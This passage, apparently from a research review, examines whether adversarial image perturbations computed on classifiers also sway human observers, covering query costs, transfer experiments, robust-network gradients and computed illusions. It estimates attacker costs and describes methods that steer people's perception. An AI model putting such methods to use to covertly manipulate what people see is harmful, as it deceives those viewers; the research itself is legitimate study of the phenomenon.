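An attacker who gives up control of individual pixels can ask fewer questions. There are fewer directions to test, and each one can change the picture enough to shift the answers by many points instead of a tiny fraction of a point.

The search that Reznik and colleagues used on classifiers adjusts only the 130 inputs of an image generator. It tests 22 candidates a round and makes at most 11,000 queries in all. 128 of the inputs control the content and layout of the picture, and the other two set the mixture of two object classes, such as lion and race car. If a person could answer as exactly as a classifier does, one search would take about six hours. If the attacker instead needed 200 yes-or-no trials to score each candidate, it would take more than 1,200 hours. The true figure is probably in between, because the search only has to rank the candidates in each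 round and can still work when some rankings are wrong.

| Task, for one person (calculated) | Trials | Hours at 2 seconds per trial | Cost at $12 to $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel gradient, one value at a time, exact graded answers | 301,056 | 167 | $2,007 to $2,509 |
| One pixel gradient at half strength, reverse correlation, yes-or-no answers | 150,528 | 84 | $1,004 to $1,254 |
| One comparison of two images that differ by one point, yes-or-no answers | 40,000 | 22 | $267 to $333 |
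| One 130-number search, exact graded answers | 11,000 | 6 | $73 to $92 |
| One 130-number search, 200 yes-or-no answers per candidate | 2,200,000 | 1,222 | $14,667 to $18,333 |

Reznik and colleagues ran this search only on classifiers, then asked people to label the finished pictures. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, did the same with a generator that has 4,096 inputs.

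Experiments that use people's choices to guide the search keep the number of adjustable features small. Rajagopalan and colleagues considered it infeasible to search their image generator's roughly 16,000 dimensions, so they let users steer a much smaller set of distortions by choosing among four pictures in each of 50 rounds. Schyns and colleagues describe an experiment using a face model with 710 adjustable numbers, 355 for shape and 355 for texture. On each trial, a participant saw six random faces of the same age, sex and ethnicity as a colleague, picked the one most like her and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. One typical participant's answers correctly recovered the colleague's thinner nose and pouting mouth.

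### Sampling from a person's choices

Sanborn and Griffiths introduced a method in 2007 that makes use of the randomness in people's answers. They called it *Markov chain Monte Carlo with people*. The participant sees two pictures, the current one x and a randomly altered version x′, and chooses the better example of a category such as "fish". The winner becomes the current picture, and the process repeats. The method assumes that the participant chooses x′ with probability

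p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′)),

where p measures how typical of the category each picture is in that person's mind. If x′ is three times as typical as x, they choose it three times out of four. After enough rounds, the chain visits pictures in proportion to p, so the visited pictures are samples from the person's idea of a fish. Experimenters don't have to average the randomness away, because the sampling depends on it.

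Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018) applied this to the input space of image generators in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*. In a first test with faces, 50 people made about 3,200 choices. The average "happy" face had a full smile, while the average face from the same number of reverse-correlation trials barely showed its teeth. In the main experiment, 650 people made 41,600 choices for ten categories, including bird, bottle and landscape. Each person made 64 choices in about five minutes, and the next person continued the chain. At 12 dollars an hour, the 4,160 choices for one category would cost about 65 dollars.

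Peterson and colleagues then used the results to sort real photographs, about 500 per category, in two groups of five categories. Assigning each photograph to the nearest category average was correct 37 percent of the time in one group and 42 percent in the other. Reverse correlation was correct 30 and 26 percent of the time, and guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. The recovered categories were therefore still crude, and each one combined responses from dozens of people rather than one person.

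*PriorProbe* (2026) applies the same method to one person's categories of facial expression, using a face model with 16 adjustable numbers. A neural network trained to recognise expressions picks the faces to propose, so the participant sees fewer faces that obviously don't belong in the category.

### What a smaller search gives up

A search through a generator can reach only the images that the generator makes. Schyns and colleagues raise the same objection to their face model, whose precise results depend on the assumptions built into it. This restriction rules out the usual kind of adversarial example. A generator with 130 inputs may produce an odd picture that one person calls a lion, but in general no setting of those inputs produces an image with every pixel value within 8/255 of a given photograph of a cat.

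The attacker could keep the changes small by adding a weighted mixture of 130 fixed patterns to the photograph and searching only over the weights. If the patterns are random and the observer's response is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the best mixture has about √(130/150,528), or 3 percent, of the effect of the best unrestricted change with the same ℓ2 size. Patterns taken from the gradients of a surrogate model could do much better if the surrogate responds to pictures roughly as the person does.

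## Do images that fool ordinary classifiers also sway people?

An attacker can rely on transfer, computing an image on neural networks and then showing it to a person. This requires no earlier trials with that person and takes little more computation than an ordinary white-box attack on the networks.

### Making an image for a target nobody can read

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested this with two additions to the attack, meant to help the images transfer. They attacked ten networks together, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never used. They also put a layer that imitates the retina in front of each network. The eye sees sharply only in about the central 5 degrees of its field, and its resolution falls off steadily outside that. Their pictures covered 14.2 degrees, so the layer blurred each part of a picture according to its distance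 from the centre. The gradient passes back through this layer to the pixels, so the attack makes few changes that the observer's eye would blur away.

To make the networks classify a cat as a dog, the researchers combined each network's probabilities for all the dog breeds on its list and averaged the resulting scores across the ten networks. They then ran a targeted PGD attack on that average, changing each pixel value by at most 32 levels on the 0–255 scale. They kept only the altered cat and dog images that fooled all ten networks. Two other networks, held out for testing, gave the intended wrong answer in 57 to 89 percent of cases.

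### What hurried observers did

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. On each trial the observer saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then the noise mask, and pressed one of two buttons. The photographs came in four versions:

- Unaltered.
- Altered towards the other class in the pair, by at most 32 levels.
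- Altered with the same perturbation turned upside down. This version is just as noisy, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the test networks' answers at most 1.5 percent of the time.
- A photograph of something else, such as an airplane, altered by up to 40 levels towards one of the two classes. Both buttons are then wrong, so a preference for the targeted one has to come from the perturbation.

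When shown the airplanes and other odd pictures, observers chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for spiders and snakes. The preference was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. This is the study's best evidence that the perturbation pushes people towards a particular answer instead of just degrading the picture.

The altered cats, spiders and vegetables also caused more mistakes. Most observers worked on more than one pair, which gives 91 combinations of person and pair. Accuracy was lower on altered photographs than on unaltered ones in 69 combinations, and lower than on the upside-down controls in 61.

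Veerabadran and colleagues later reported the same data as the first experiment of their 2023 paper, so the two papers do not count as separate confirmations. They estimated that people's error rate was on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down controls (95 percent confidence interval). On the same comparison, the two test networks lost between 72 and 89 percentage points of accuracy.

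Elsayed and colleagues showed the pictures only briefly, partly to keep people's accuracy low enough to reveal a small effect. Showing a picture briefly and then a mask is also thought to limit feedback in the brain, in which later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. The networks in the study had no such feedback, so human vision should resemble them more under these conditions.

The result applies only to people who see an image for less than a tenth of a second, choose between two answers, and are shown a change large enough to notice on the screen. Early evidence that the effect fades with a longer look was thin. For one altered image of a spider, which people often called a snake after a brief look, that evidence came from an email survey of 13 people.

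Veerabadran and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, with 50 people recruited online and no time limit. People misclassified 13.5 percent of the altered photographs and 8.9 percent of the upside-down controls. This 4.6-point gap is about as large as the smallest plausible effect when the images were flashed briefly, so extra time did not remove the effect. The researchers concede that the perturbation may have hidden parts of the animal that people need to see, which would also explain some of the errors under brief viewing.

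### Guessing what the machine saw

Researchers can also look for common ground by giving people unlimited time and asking them what a network would call a picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments of this kind in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In most of them, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess the answer. Many of the pictures were "fooling images" rather than altered photographs. Other researchers had evolved these abstract patterns by computer until a network confidently classified them as, say, a bagel or a pinwheel.

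Between 81 and 98 percent of participants matched the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure gives little information about how often each person agreed with the network. In the versions with 48 possible labels, a participant who matched the network on 2 of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched on exactly 1. By that rule, about 45 percent of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 real participants in those versions agreed with the network on most of the pictures.

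| Task | Participants above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling image: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
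| Match a label to one of 8 static-like images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit, 9 options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a small patch of noise, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Object with an altered surface, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

People agree with the network more often than chance in every average, but how often depends heavily on which wrong answers they are offered. The network classified one fooling image, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered their participants "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing curve. With wrong answers picked this way for ten images, agreement was 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, compared with 49.8 percent with random wrong answers.

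The choice of picture mattered as much. For the same ten categories, participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images that people had rated most like the category and below chance on those rated least like it, though the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images, and participants did not match the network above chance on any of them.

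People who can guess a machine's label for a picture can find some feature that fits the label, but they may not see the object. Zhou and Firestone make this distinction themselves. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a network has no way to report only the resemblance. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, adds that participants who know the machine made a mistake are looking for its cause, which is a different task from recognising the picture. Telling participants about the machine may matter less than this suggests, because people who were simply asked "What is this?" agreed with the network about as often. But they too had to pick one of 48 labels, even if none seemed right.

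The dispute does little to settle whether small perturbations sway people. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, even with only two labels to choose from.

### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested small perturbations without rushing participants. They call the original object in an altered photograph the *predominant signal* and the perturbation the *subordinate signal*. A network's answer follows the subordinate signal, but a person's follows the predominant one so strongly that any influence from the perturbation is hard to measure. The researchers therefore showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions contain the same original object, so it can't determine which one people choose.

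The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks, limiting them to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. At each step of the attack, they randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture so that the result would not depend on the viewer's screen or seating position. The pictures stayed on screen until the participant chose. The bias in the table is the percentage of the time people chose the version the networks favoured, minus 50. The table also gives its 95 percent confidence interval.

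| Experiment | The two versions (example) | Participants | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same photograph altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

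Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In Experiment 2, the attack might merely have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. Experiment 3 avoids this by using the same perturbation in both pictures, flipped in one of them, but the unflipped version looks more distorted, and people might pick it for that reason. In Experiment 4, the same pair appeared with two different questions, and people's choices changed with the question, which a general preference for sharp or distorted pictures cannot explain. However, the task was strange, since participants had to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

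The bias grew with the perturbation budget, but it was already reliable at 2 levels out of 255. At that budget in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 52 percent of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The pictures that worked best on that network were only slightly more likely to work on people. The correlation between the network's bias and the human bias for each picture ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments.

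A two-point bias is too small to detect in one participant's results. Each participant completed 96 real trials, or 24 per budget if the trials were evenly divided. The standard error of one person's score at one budget is about 10 points, five times the size of the effect. With 389 people it falls to about half a point, which is why the average is reliable. Detecting a two-point bias in one person at two standard errors would take about 2,500 trials, or nearly an hour and a half at two seconds each. The group average doesn't show how the bias is spread across people.

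Small average effects could still matter to someone who can show a picture to millions of people. Elsayed and colleagues imagined a photograph of a politician altered to seem less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues tested only categories such as cats and bottles, and they note that nobody knows whether the method works on a judgment like trust.

### Which networks make the better images?

When Veerabadran and colleagues measured people's choices, they could not detect a reliably strong gain from the retinal layer. Elsayed and colleagues had thought the layer probably helped, because a cat photograph looked less like a dog when they left it out.

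To test whether the type of network matters, Veerabadran and colleagues trained a group of convolutional networks and a group of self-attention networks on the same data. Convolutional networks, which Elsayed and colleagues used, apply small filters across the picture and combine the results in stages. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. When the researchers repeated Experiment 4 with each group's images separately, people chose the predicted picture 51.5 percent of the time for the convolutional images and 52.5 percent for the self-attention images, a difference that could be due to chance.

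A fifth experiment compared the two kinds of network directly. It showed 396 people two versions of the same photograph, one altered by each kind of network towards the same class, with changes limited to 16 levels. People chose the self-attention version as more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. This clear difference is consistent with the small one in the separate tests, because showing the versions side by side removes most of the other variation.

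Shape is the likely reason. The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture (46.9 against 41.7 percent on a standard measure), and their perturbations contained more edges, often along outlines already in the photograph. People also tended to prefer whichever perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed by eye that the attack on their own images often broke up an object's outline or strengthened it.

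### Do people notice the alteration?

People who can see a perturbation might be swayed by a conscious guess about what the experimenter wants, so it matters how visible the perturbation is. Visibility varies with the pictures and the attack, even under the same limit on the size of the perturbation.

After seeing examples, 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) looked at bird photographs one at a time and said whether each had been altered. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but recognised most of the altered photographs at 4/255 and more than 80 percent at 8/255. The 26 volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) had an easier task because they saw each altered face next to the original, but they still performed at chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8 percent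 of the time at 8/255.

Both the subjects and the attacks differed, and the choice of attack alone can make a large difference. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people each received 40 pictures, all altered by up to 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84 percent of the pictures made with one attack and about 30 percent of those made with M-Attack.

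Dropping the pixel limit has not made alterations easier to hide. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 people on images from six attacks that recolour a photograph or partly regenerate it with an image generator. On a five-point scale, people rated the altered pictures as noticeably less genuine than real ones for all six attacks, although several of the attacks' inventors had described the results as imperceptible.

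The people judging birds could rarely spot a change at 2/255, the smallest budget in Veerabadran's experiments. The bird experiment used different pictures and a different attack, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can show the two-point bias without recognizing the perturbation.

### What people say the picture shows

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choice between the two pictures was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. Someone with no time limit still calls an altered vase a vase. The bias is reliable, but it appears when people must make a choice that the original object cannot settle.

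*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports the one contrary result, that images from common attacks on leading classifiers often make people give the wrong label, and contrasts this with the finding of Elsayed and colleagues. The paper treats these as cases in which the original label no longer fits what people see. On that reading, the attack has changed or ruined the picture itself, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

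## Can adversarially trained models find small changes that people do fall for?

Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams used ordinary networks to compute images that shifted people's answers by a few percentage points. Adversarially trained networks are much better stand-ins for human vision. An attacker who follows their gradients far enough can make a photograph of a dog look like a fish to people as well as to the network, and the altered photograph is still much closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than two unrelated photographs are to each other.

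### Why adversarial training changes the gradient

An attacker who changes a photograph step by step to raise an ordinary network's score for some class usually ends up with a grainy copy of the photograph. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe an earlier finding that the same procedure on an adversarially trained network produces pictures that closely resemble the class. They found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of a picture. The effect is therefore not specific to adversarial training.

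*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. Photographs occupy only a thin part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Any small change to a photograph has an on-manifold component, which leads towards other plausible photographs, for example by lengthening an ear, and an off-manifold component, which leads to pixel patterns that no camera produces. Labelled photographs teach a network how to respond to on-manifold changes, because photographs differ from one another in that way. They hardly constrain its response to off-manifold changes, and an ordinary network ends up sensitive to those too.

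Robust training penalises sensitivity to small changes of every kind. In its simplest form the penalty is the squared length of the gradient, and because the two components are perpendicular, it splits into a sum:

‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖²

Training can shrink the off-manifold term without making the network any worse at classifying photographs. Shrinking the on-manifold term makes the network worse at telling cats from dogs, so much of that term remains, and the gradient ends up pointing mostly towards other plausible photographs. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of a network's response equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. They did not prove that robust training always reduces that share, and rely on experiments for that step.

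They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, to increasing levels of robustness. At first, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. At higher levels, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients can show how to change a picture to make it a more probable example of its class. The match was best at an intermediate level of robustness.

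Conversely, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and those classifiers resisted attacks better. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on the manifold explanation to justify measuring perceptual distance with adversarially trained networks.

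### Gaziv's experiment

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether people respond to these gradients. They used four versions of ResNet-50, a common image network. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Their photographs came from nine categories: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph, they computed one untargeted image and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories. They repeated this at budgets from 0.1 to 50, with 200 to 2,000 PGD steps per image.

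The observers were 119 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On each trial, the observer pressed a button in the middle of the screen and saw a picture there for 200 milliseconds. After a 200-millisecond blank, nine labelled buttons appeared in random positions, and the observer chose one with no time limit. At least two people judged each image in the analysis. That is too few to say much about any single image, so the results are averages over many images and observers.

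At a budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's answers to the untargeted images from the network trained at 3 did not name the original category. The error rate was 11.6 percent on unaltered photographs and 13.4 percent with random noise of the same size, according to the supplement to the paper's published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

The 90 percent figure shows that the perturbation kept people from recognizing the original category, but it doesn't show that they saw a different one. An observer guessing at random among the nine buttons would also miss the original category 89 percent of the time. With targeted images at the same perturbation budget, observers chose the attacker's category about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing.

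Targeted images from the ordinary network had no effect on people. Neither did a simpler method, in which Gaziv and colleagues blended the photograph with a real picture of the target category until the change reached the limit of 30.

The amount of adversarial training mattered, and the network trained at a budget of 1 worked poorly. Observers began to choose the target more than 10 percent of the time at a budget of about 9 with the network trained at 3, and at about 11 with the network trained at 10. This is roughly what the manifold explanation predicts, although three training levels are too few to show which level works best.

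People still typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second copy of the network did to show the same amount of disruption.

Looking longer did not help people much. The researchers showed untargeted images with a budget of 20 for between 17 and 800 milliseconds. Disruption was about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and at most slightly higher for shorter views. The experiment does not show what people would say if they could study the picture for as long as they liked.

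The method also worked from other starting points. The table gives the share of answers that named the target when the budget was 30 and the network had been trained at a budget of 3.

| Starting picture | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Photograph from the same collection | 60% |
| Photograph of the same nine categories from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media | 55% |
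| Random noise | 70% |

The high figure for noise is partly due to forced choice. The researchers note that images grown from noise often look unconvincing for some categories, but observers had nine buttons and no "none of these" option. Since noise contains no competing object, a faint hint of a frog is enough for them to press "frog".

They also targeted categories outside the network's nine-way task, such as koala, octopus and zebra. They averaged the network's internal features over 60 pictures of the new category and changed the photograph to move its features towards that average. People still tended to choose the target animal, though less often than before. When the researchers targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, people's answers often split between them.

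### Where ordinary and robust models differ

The ordinary ResNet-50 is a good classifier, so it would be hard to predict from its accuracy that it is a poor guide to human perception. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found the same mismatch in models of the brain in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*.

A brain model of this kind predicts how strongly a brain region responds to a picture, using a fitted weighted sum of an image network's internal features. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. They modelled three regions, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. Models built on 14 ordinary networks predicted the responses about equally well.

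Then they attacked the models, looking for the change within an ℓ2 budget of 5 that would shift the predicted response most. In a pilot test, people could not detect noise of this size. In the ordinary models, a tiny change could push the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range, while a shuffled version of the same change did almost nothing. The robust models' predictions shifted much less.

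McNeal and Ratan Murty next tested whether a change computed on one model would affect another. Changes computed on one ordinary model mostly did not transfer to other ordinary models. These models' sensitive directions barely overlapped, even though the models predicted similar brain responses to unaltered pictures. The robust models' sensitive directions overlapped more, and changes computed on them transferred better, especially to other robust models.

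The researchers also increased the perturbation until it had the same effect on each model. Ordinary models needed so little change that the picture looked unchanged. Robust models needed a larger change, and that change made visual sense. Raising the predicted response of the face region made the picture more face-like, and lowering the response of the scene region blurred or erased parts of the scene.

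The two kinds of model therefore differ mainly in how they respond to small changes around a given picture, which is what an attacker learns from a surrogate model. McNeal and Ratan Murty showed that robust models agree better with one another and produce sensible changes, but they did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of model-guided changes on chosen sites in the macaque brain.

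Tausani and colleagues had people and a range of networks classify generated images, some optimised for an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 and others for an ordinary one. Every robust network's performance closely tracked the human average, but only some of the ordinary networks' did.

### What the images cost

One A100, a data-centre graphics processor, generated 100 of Gaziv's images in five minutes, or at most three seconds per image. The adversarial training took eight days on four A100s, or 768 processor-hours.

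If a processor rents for two dollars an hour, training costs about 1,540 dollars and each image about 0.17 cents. An attacker who makes only 100 images pays more than 15 dollars for each, nearly all of it for training. At 100,000 images, the total cost falls to about 1.7 cents per image, less than Reznik and colleagues paid for one human judgment.

A newcomer can avoid training new networks, because Gaziv and colleagues have published theirs, along with the images and the observers' anonymised answers. Some of the networks were copied from an earlier public library.

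The researchers computed every perturbation from the network alone and used people only to test the result. The network had learned from human judgments in a loose sense, because people had labelled the ImageNet photographs. But those labels already existed, and they contain no information about the person who looks at the altered picture.

Measuring one pixel gradient at half strength by questioning a person would cost about 1,000 dollars, and the gradient would apply to only one photograph. For roughly 1,500 dollars, the attacker can train a network that supplies gradients for any photograph. An attack on the network takes at least 200 gradients per image, and measuring 200 by questioning a person would cost about 200,000 dollars.

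### Is a budget of 30 small?

Gaziv and colleagues call budgets of up to 30 units small because random changes of that size barely affect people's answers and two photographs are typically more than four times that far apart. The blending test supports this. Moving a photograph 30 units in a straight line towards another gives a mixture with about 23 percent of the second photograph, and observers still named the object in the first.

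Random noise is a weak comparison, though, and Tramèr and colleagues give a better one. Besides the pineapple, which took a change of 19, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry in a second photograph, with a change of 22. Both changes are well under the limit of 30, and an observer who says "strawberry" is right.

The blending test doesn't answer this objection, because a blend spreads the new picture thinly over the whole frame, while a pasted strawberry concentrates the change where it affects what people see. Gaziv and colleagues did not compare their images with photographs that had a small object pasted in, which would have been a harder test.

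A better measure of distance would not settle the question either. Suppose a measure always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone could then classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to show that building such a measure is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

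The 60 percent average doesn't settle whether an altered photograph now contains the new object. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues required 70 percent of a panel to agree on the new label, and we can't tell from the average how many of Gaziv's images would pass that test. Nearly everyone may see the target in some images and hardly anyone in others, or every image may divide people in the same proportion. Where nearly everyone sees a fish, the fairest description is that the attacker has drawn a fish with very little change, using what was already in the photograph.

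In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, researchers attacked their best robust CIFAR-10 classifier with AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, then showed people the images that fooled it. From this small test, they estimated that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label. They call these images invalid and argue that benchmarks should not count them against a classifier, because one that sees as people do would also be marked wrong on them.

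This objection doesn't affect Gaziv and colleagues' main claim, which doesn't depend on observers being wrong. They tested the assumption that small changes to a photograph never change what people see in it. A slightly changed picture that most people see as a different animal contradicts that assumption, whether or not those people are right. The researchers call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes". The objection does rule out the stronger claim that people have the same defect as an ordinary classifier that calls a panda a gibbon when the picture looks unchanged to people.

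Attacks on classifiers typically use ℓ2 budgets of 3 or less. In Gaziv's experiment, the target rate did not pass 10 percent until the budget reached about 9, so there is no sign that the targeted images could steer people at the budgets that fool ordinary networks.

The changes may also be too visible for an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed. The task asked observers only for a category, so it did not measure whether the pictures looked altered. But a change of 30, even when spread evenly, is above the 16/255 per pixel value at which people in other studies often picked out altered photographs.

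### What the surrogate gets wrong

Robust networks also assign many pictures to classes where no person would put them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until the network assigned a chosen class more than 90 percent probability. They repeated this many times to sample the pictures that the network confidently classifies as, for example, cats. They then estimated how many independent directions these pictures vary in.

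Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary substantially in about 10 directions. Images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions, as the idea predicts, but the regions of the most robust networks still extended in about 250 directions.

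Most of the sampled pictures looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only with the most robust networks, and only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. An attacker who starts from a photograph has an advantage, because the photograph already contains outlines and textures that the gradient can reshape.

Reznik and colleagues tested the surrogates more directly in November 2026, using *controversial stimuli*, which are images made so that two models confidently label them differently. If one model labels an image "lion" and the other labels it "race car", a person's answer shows which model is closer to human judgment. Earlier experiments had built such images pixel by pixel, and the results were often unrecognisable when both models were robust. Reznik and colleagues instead searched for them with an image generator, which kept object-like forms in the pictures.

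They tested all six pairs of their four robust classifiers, using eight classes that included lion, tailed frog and garbage truck. For each pair, and each way of assigning the two classifiers different classes, they ran at least eight searches and kept the three best images, which gave 1,008 images in total. They scored an image by the lower of the two classifiers' probabilities for their assigned classes, so a high score required both probabilities to be high. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence.

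| What predicts one participant's choice | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to split them from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the other classifiers | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

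The experiment's design partly determines the scores in the top row, so they are less damning than they look. The two classifiers used in the search give opposite answers on every image, and the participant has to agree with one of them. Each judgment therefore counts as a hit for one classifier and a miss for the other, so the four scores must average 50 percent, as the reported scores do.

The design makes the four classifiers' scores average 50 percent, but a single classifier can score higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent on its own images, which means the other three would have averaged about 38 percent. In the real data, no classifier stood out, even on images where all ten participants agreed. On those images, the four scored between 45.3 and 54.5 percent. None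 of them is clearly closer to human judgment than the others, but the first row cannot show how far all four are from people in general.

The 17 classifiers that played no part in making the images are more useful for that. They agreed with a participant 67.3 percent of the time, 14 points less often than two participants agreed with each other. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2 percent of the time, so they do not share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures. A classifier's agreement with people did not correlate significantly with its size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack.

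The 14-point gap comes from a comparison that still favours people, because the pictures were chosen for being hard for machines. The search looked for pictures that confuse robust classifiers, and the 17 are also robust classifiers, some with similar designs, so they probably do worse here than they would on ordinary photographs. Nobody has made a matching set by searching for pictures that two people disagree about, and people's 81.3 percent would presumably fall on such a set.

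Reznik's results are compatible with Gaziv's because the two experiments test different things. Gaziv tests whether the network's gradient moves people in the intended direction, using images within a distance of 30 from a photograph. Reznik's images can lie anywhere the generator reaches. Adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer constant close to the training photographs, and does not determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should run further out. But Gaziv's successful images were up to ten times as far from a photograph as the distance of 3 used in training, so the network's gradient can still steer people some way beyond the range it was trained on.

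The networks were also trained differently, Reznik's under a per-pixel limit and Gaziv's most effective ones under an ℓ2 limit. Gaziv and colleagues tried per-pixel training too, but those networks moved people towards a target significantly less. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for other kinds of robustness, and nobody appears to have run the same test on Gaziv's ℓ2-trained networks.

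## Are people cheaper to mislead when the change need not be small?

Elsayed's, Veerabadran's and Gaziv's teams mostly started from ordinary photographs and limited how much they could change them, though whether Gaziv's budget of 30 is small is disputable. An attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, but a person who then said "dog" would be right. To show that the person made a mistake, the attacker must check the answer against some other fact, such as an object's real colour or the word a speaker actually said. Several teams have made or found material that people get wrong by this standard, without measuring anyone's pixel gradient.

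### Illusions computed from a theory of vision

In 2015 a photograph of a dress became famous because most viewers saw it as blue and black, while about a third saw white and gold. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, set out to compute new pictures of this kind. They relied on a theory that treats vision as Bayesian inference. A viewer starts with expectations about the world, for example that daylight is more common than bright green light, and combines them with the image to infer the most likely scene:

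p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

They explain the method with a thermometer. Suppose summer highs in a city average 70 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2. If it reads 100, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of 95.86 degrees, because such heat is rare. For the estimate to be 100, the thermometer would have to read 104.8. To make an illusion, they do the same calculation with an image in place of the reading, looking for one that makes the model infer a scene they have chosen, or any wrong one.

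No formula gives the answer for pictures, so a program samples likely scenes in a long random walk. Chandra and colleagues wrote a programming language that computes derivatives through every step of the walk. Gradient descent can then adjust the scene, much as it adjusts pixels in a white-box attack.

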